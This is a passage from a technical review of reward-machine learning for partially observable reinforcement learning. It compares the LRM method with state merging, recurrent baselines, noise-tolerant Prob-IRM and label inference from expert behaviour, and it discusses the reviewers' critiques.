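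It is also fast. Wu and colleagues compared it with two other methods on small grid worlds with tasks in several stages:

| Grid | State merging | Integer programming | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1.3 s | 5.3 s | 104 s |
| 4×4 | 3.9 s | about 5,500 s | over 6,000 s |
| 5×5 | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

The integer-programming method, from *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024), looks for steps with the same state, action and next state but different rewards, and finds the smallest machine that explains the differences. It needs no labelling function. The hidden-Markov method, from *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2022), estimates the probabilities of a combined model of the world and the task, then extracts the task's automaton from that model. Both methods assume that the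 agent sees the state of the world but not its progress through the task. They were not designed to find the memory that an agent needs in the cookie domain, so these timings show little about how state merging would compare with the LRM search.

Wu and colleagues did not run the 2019 method because they argued that the time and quality of a local search depend only on how one tunes it. The running time is a choice, but one can fix it and measure the quality, as Toro Icarte and colleagues did when they gave four solvers ten minutes each.

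Another difference is that state merging, as Wu and colleagues use it, requires a deterministic world, where the same history and action always lead to the same observation. The cookie domain isn't deterministic. After the same button press and the same walk, the agent sometimes finds a cookie in the green room and sometimes doesn't, so a single node of the tree can have conflicting observations before any merging begins. The LRM objective allows for this because a prediction set can hold both labels.

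Merging can handle randomness if it compares frequencies instead of looking for a single contradiction. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach to turn a recurrent network's policy into a finite-state machine, merging two nodes when a statistical test finds no difference in the behaviour that follows them. Wu and colleagues suggest extending their own method with probabilistic automata. A similar test on recorded observations could also detect the effect of the force in the gravity domain, which prediction sets miss because the force changes how often the agent reaches the cookie but not whether it can.

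## Did learned machines beat recurrent networks, and how far does the result reach?

The symbol and 2-keys domains share the cookie domain's floor plan. The agent again sees only the room it is in, and 5% of its actions fail.

In the symbol domain, the blue and green rooms each contain the same three symbols. The orange room shows one of them, sometimes with an arrow. A club with a right arrow means the agent must go to the club in the east room, while a club without an arrow means either club is correct. The episode ends when the agent reaches any symbol, with a reward of 1 for a correct one and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that has forgotten the instruction does best to avoid all the symbols, because a random choice among the six is right one time in three without an arrow and one time in six with one, and the average reward is negative in both cases.

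In the 2-keys domain, the coffee is in the orange room behind two doors, and each door needs its own key. Every episode starts with both keys in the green room, both in the blue room, or one in each. The agent has to find the keys, carry one to the first door and come back for the other, which takes at least four trips through the hallway. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the coffee.

### Six agents with the same information

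Toro Icarte and colleagues compared two agents that learned a reward machine (LRM agents) with four that did not. The LRM agents differed only in how they learned their policy: one used DDQN and the other DQRM. Of the other four, one was a plain DDQN agent that received its last ten observations in place of a memory. The remaining three used A3C, ACER and PPO, which adjust the policy directly, and each had an LSTM to summarise the past.

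All six received the same input: grids of zeros and ones that mark the agent's position, the visible squares and each kind of object, plus the current room, whether the agent carries a key, and every fact the labelling function detects. The recurrent agents therefore had the labels too, but they had to work out which inputs to remember. A reward machine changes state only in response to labels, and a person had chosen those labels with the task in mind. In 2-keys, for example, the detectors distinguish a room with exactly one key from a room with exactly two, which is what the agent should remember.

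The comparison thus measures the combined benefit of a discrete memory and a good hint about what to store. An LSTM that read only the sequence of labels, without repeats, would have helped separate the two, but neither the 2019 paper nor the preprint includes such an agent.

### The rewards

The published curves show the total reward in every 10,000 training steps. For the LRM agents, they show the median of 30 runs. For the baselines, they show the best result from any run in that period, out of 30 runs for each recurrent method and 5 for plain DDQN, so a baseline's curve can be higher than any single run's. In the published NeurIPS reviews, Reviewer 1 called this unequal treatment "unnecessary and a bit odd", but it favours the baselines. It also suits their tuning, because Toro Icarte and colleagues chose each recurrent run's learning rate and LSTM size (64 to 512 units) at random, and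 a median would have mixed good settings with bad ones.

Even so, the LRM agents easily beat the baselines. In the 2019 paper, they came close to the optimal policy in the cookie and symbol domains. In the preprint, they reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close in the symbol domain. In 2-keys, DQRM ended with a considerably better policy than DDQN in both versions. All the baselines did better than random play, but none made much progress in any domain. In the symbol domain, an agent can beat random play just by staying away from every symbol.

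DQRM also learned faster than DDQN, but less steadily when tabu search found the machine. One reason is that DQRM is more sensitive to a poor machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues suspect another is that tabu search found worse machines.

The single pair of runs with a handwritten 2-keys machine suggests how DQRM and DDQN differ. Both agents moved at random for 50,000 steps and then began to learn. Over the next 100,000 steps, the DQRM agent spent less time in the hallway and the coffee room than the DDQN agent. From then until step 500,000, the DQRM agent was mostly in the hallway, as a good solution requires, while the DDQN agent kept getting stuck in various parts of the map. This pattern fits Toro Icarte and colleagues' explanation that DQRM gains from sharing experience across machine states.

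After a million steps, most of the difference between the two solutions came from what the agents did after finding no keys in the south room. The DDQN agent walked in and out of the empty room many times before it tried the north room. The DQRM agent went directly north, but entered and left that room a few times before picking up a key. Both were almost optimal from the first key onwards. If each agent repeated its recorded solution, DQRM would collect about 120 coffees in 10,000 steps and DDQN about 98.

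### What the reviewers doubted

Reviewer 1 expected plain DDQN to solve the tasks with a long enough history and asked whether ten observations were too few. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue in the preprint that ten observations hold enough information if the agent can figure out how to use them, because the shortest path between any two rooms takes fewer than ten steps.

That is true of an agent that already walks straight to its goal, but one that is still learning wanders, and the useful observation may be more than ten steps old by the time the agent has crossed the hallway. The argument is weaker still in 2-keys, where the agent sees two keys, carries one to a door and returns for the other. That round trip may well take more than ten steps even without mistakes. Neither version reports a run with a longer history, so the DDQN baseline shows little about what a longer history could do.

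Reviewer 3 asked for standard POMDP benchmarks or practical tasks, and Reviewer 2 found the experiments sound but "tiny in content". The preprint tests more search methods but keeps the same three worlds. The worlds differ in what the agent has to remember, but not in size or layout, so they can't show how well the method works on larger maps or with many more labels.

Reviewer 3 also considered LRM a kind of model-based method, because it learns to predict what comes next, and wanted another such method among the baselines. The reviewer suggested a Bayesian approach by Finale Doshi-Velez and co-authors, which Toro Icarte and colleagues cite but did not run.

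This omission matters because A3C, ACER and PPO learn what to store in memory from rewards, and an agent that rarely finishes a task sees few of those. The LRM search learns from every change of label, including those in the first 200,000 random steps, when rewards are scarce. Some of its advantage may therefore come from learning to predict rather than from using a finite-state machine, and another predictive method might share it. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that these three recurrent agents, trained on reward alone, did much worse than an agent with a predictive memory built from well-chosen labels.

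Reviewer 1 asked about scalability, specifically how long the search takes and how often the agent repeats it. The search takes under two and a half minutes for a million steps on 62 processor cores. Neither version of the paper reports how often agents replaced their machines. After reading the author response, Reviewer 1 considered the concerns addressed.

### A cookie domain with known rules

In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, Rens and Raskin (2020) used a modified version of the cookie domain in which actions always succeed. Their agent already knows how its actions change the world and only has to learn how rewards depend on the past. In their main example, a jeweller pays nothing if the agent has just sold its treasure map to a competitor, but pays 35 if the agent brings treasure.

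The agent learns with L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning finite automata by asking questions. It picks a sequence of observations, finds out which rewards follow, and builds a machine from the answers. It then tests the machine and uses any wrong prediction to improve it. The agent must be able to reset the environment whenever it tries another sequence.

Rens and Raskin see this guidance as the main difference from LRM, whose agent uses whatever traces its random steps and later policy produce. In the 2-keys domain, where random steps seldom open both doors, an agent that sought out informative sequences might need far less data. Rens and Raskin also credit LRM with transitions that can depend on combinations of facts, whereas transitions in their own machines depend on single observations. Their experiment does not replicate the 2019 result, because their agent knows the rules of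 the world and so faces a much easier problem.

### When the detectors make mistakes

All the LRM results assume that the labels are correct. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to handle noisy detectors. This is hard because a single false reading can enlarge a prediction set. Suppose the cookie detector occasionally reports a cookie in an empty room. While the machine is in u0, the agent walks from the hallway into the green room and gets the label for green with a cookie. This adds a fourth label to the prediction set, so every hallway visit in u0 now adds log 4 instead of log 3 to the objective, however rare the error is.

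If the detector also misses real cookies occasionally, the hallway's prediction set for every machine state will contain all five labels once there is enough data. Each visit then adds a penalty of log 5, the same as with a one-state machine, so the machine with memory no longer scores better in the search. Until then, each label new to a prediction set also triggers another search.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, a method that tolerates such mistakes. Its labelling function gives a probability for each event instead of a yes or no. Prob-IRM samples ten definite versions of each recorded trace, with likely readings appearing more often than unlikely ones. A logic-programming system then searches for a machine that correctly classifies the sampled traces as successes, failures or unfinished attempts.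 The system penalises a machine for each trace it gets wrong, in proportion to how often that trace was sampled, and for each rule it contains. It can therefore ignore a rare false reading that would take a more complicated machine to explain.

While acting, the agent keeps a probability for every machine state. In one example, a coffee detector is right 99% of the time, but only 2 of the 108 squares have coffee, so it can give a false alarm on the other 106. When the detector fires, the chance that the agent has coffee is 65%, so the agent splits its belief 65/35 between the two machine states.

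Parac and colleagues tested six tasks, three in the office grid and three in a continuous world where the agent steers a ball among twelve moving coloured balls. They set the detector's confidence, meaning the probability that an event has happened when the detector reports it, to 100%, 90% or 80%. In the main experiments, only the detectors for the first event a task requires were noisy.

| Task | Goal | Prob-IRM | PPO with an LSTM |
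|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | fetch coffee, then go to the office | solved at every noise level | never succeeded consistently |
| CoffeeMail | fetch coffee and mail in either order, then go to the office | solved at every noise level | failed |
| VisitABCD | visit four places in order | solved at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | failed |
| RGB | touch red, green and blue in order | solved at every noise level | learned much more slowly |
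| RG-B | touch red before green, and blue at any time | solved at every noise level | learned more slowly but solved it |
| RGBC | touch red, green, blue and cyan in order | solved at every noise level | made no progress |

With coffee on 2 of 108 squares, a detector must be right about 99.5% of the time to reach 80% confidence, so that level is less noisy than it sounds. At 80% confidence, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places in order, less well with four, and far worse with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful trace without errors falls exponentially with the length of the task.

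They also replaced the simulated detectors for the Coffee task with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.94 for coffee but only 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the decorations that the agent must avoid. With detectors this poor, even an agent given a correct handwritten machine didn't learn a good policy, and Prob-IRM did only slightly worse.

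### A second look at recurrent memory

The same experiments are a more recent test of recurrent networks, and the LSTM agent again did badly on most tasks. It failed on all three office tasks even with perfect labels, so noise was not the cause. But it eventually solved RG-B, which is surprising given the 2019 results.

This baseline was also at a disadvantage. Its LSTM had 32 units, the largest size that Parac and colleagues tried but fewer than any LSTM in the 2019 experiments. They chose all the settings on the Coffee task and kept them for the other five. The agents with machines also received extra rewards for progress towards the goal, which the LSTM agent did not. On Coffee, Prob-IRM reached a similar final level without these rewards, though it took longer, so they don't explain the whole gap there. A larger and separately tuned LSTM might still do better.

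The tasks also differ more fundamentally from the cookie domain because only the rewards and the end of the episode depend on history, as in the original coffee task. Prob-IRM learns its machine from whether each episode succeeded or failed, so the machine doesn't need to record a hidden fact that affects only what the agent will see next. Its results show that reward machines can work with imperfect labels when they track progress through a task, but not that an LRM agent could track a hidden cookie with a faulty detector.

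### Learning without labels

A person also has to choose the detectors. Reviewer 3 considered this far from trivial and asked for examples from other problems. Toro Icarte and colleagues list automating the choice as future work.

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay infer the labelling function and the machine's transitions together from the behaviour of an expert who already performs the task well, without seeing labels, rewards or machine states. If the expert stands on the same square twice and acts differently, the two histories must have led to different machine states. Each such pair rules out some combinations of labels and transitions, and a logic solver finds those that remain.

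In one test, an expert patrols four areas, A to D, on a 4×4 grid. From histories of up to nine steps, the method recovered both the patrol machine and the grouping of squares into areas. The solver returned 36 solutions, which differed only in the names of the states and labels. The histories produced 414 million distinguishing pairs, which took up about 25 gigabytes. A second version of the method queries only the pairs that split the remaining candidates most evenly. It needed about 292,000 pairs and half the computing time. With its larger sample of candidates, it found the correct solutions in 96.6% of 30 trials by the time histories reached 13 steps.

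This does not yet free an LRM agent from hand-made labels. Shehab and colleagues assume that the learner knows how actions change the world and how likely the expert is to take each action after each history. An LRM agent knows neither, and it needs the machine to learn good behaviour. The expert also sees the full state and needs memory only to keep track of the task. Shehab and colleagues distinguish this from the memory an agent needs because it cannot see the full state, and they propose connecting their method to research on partial observability next.
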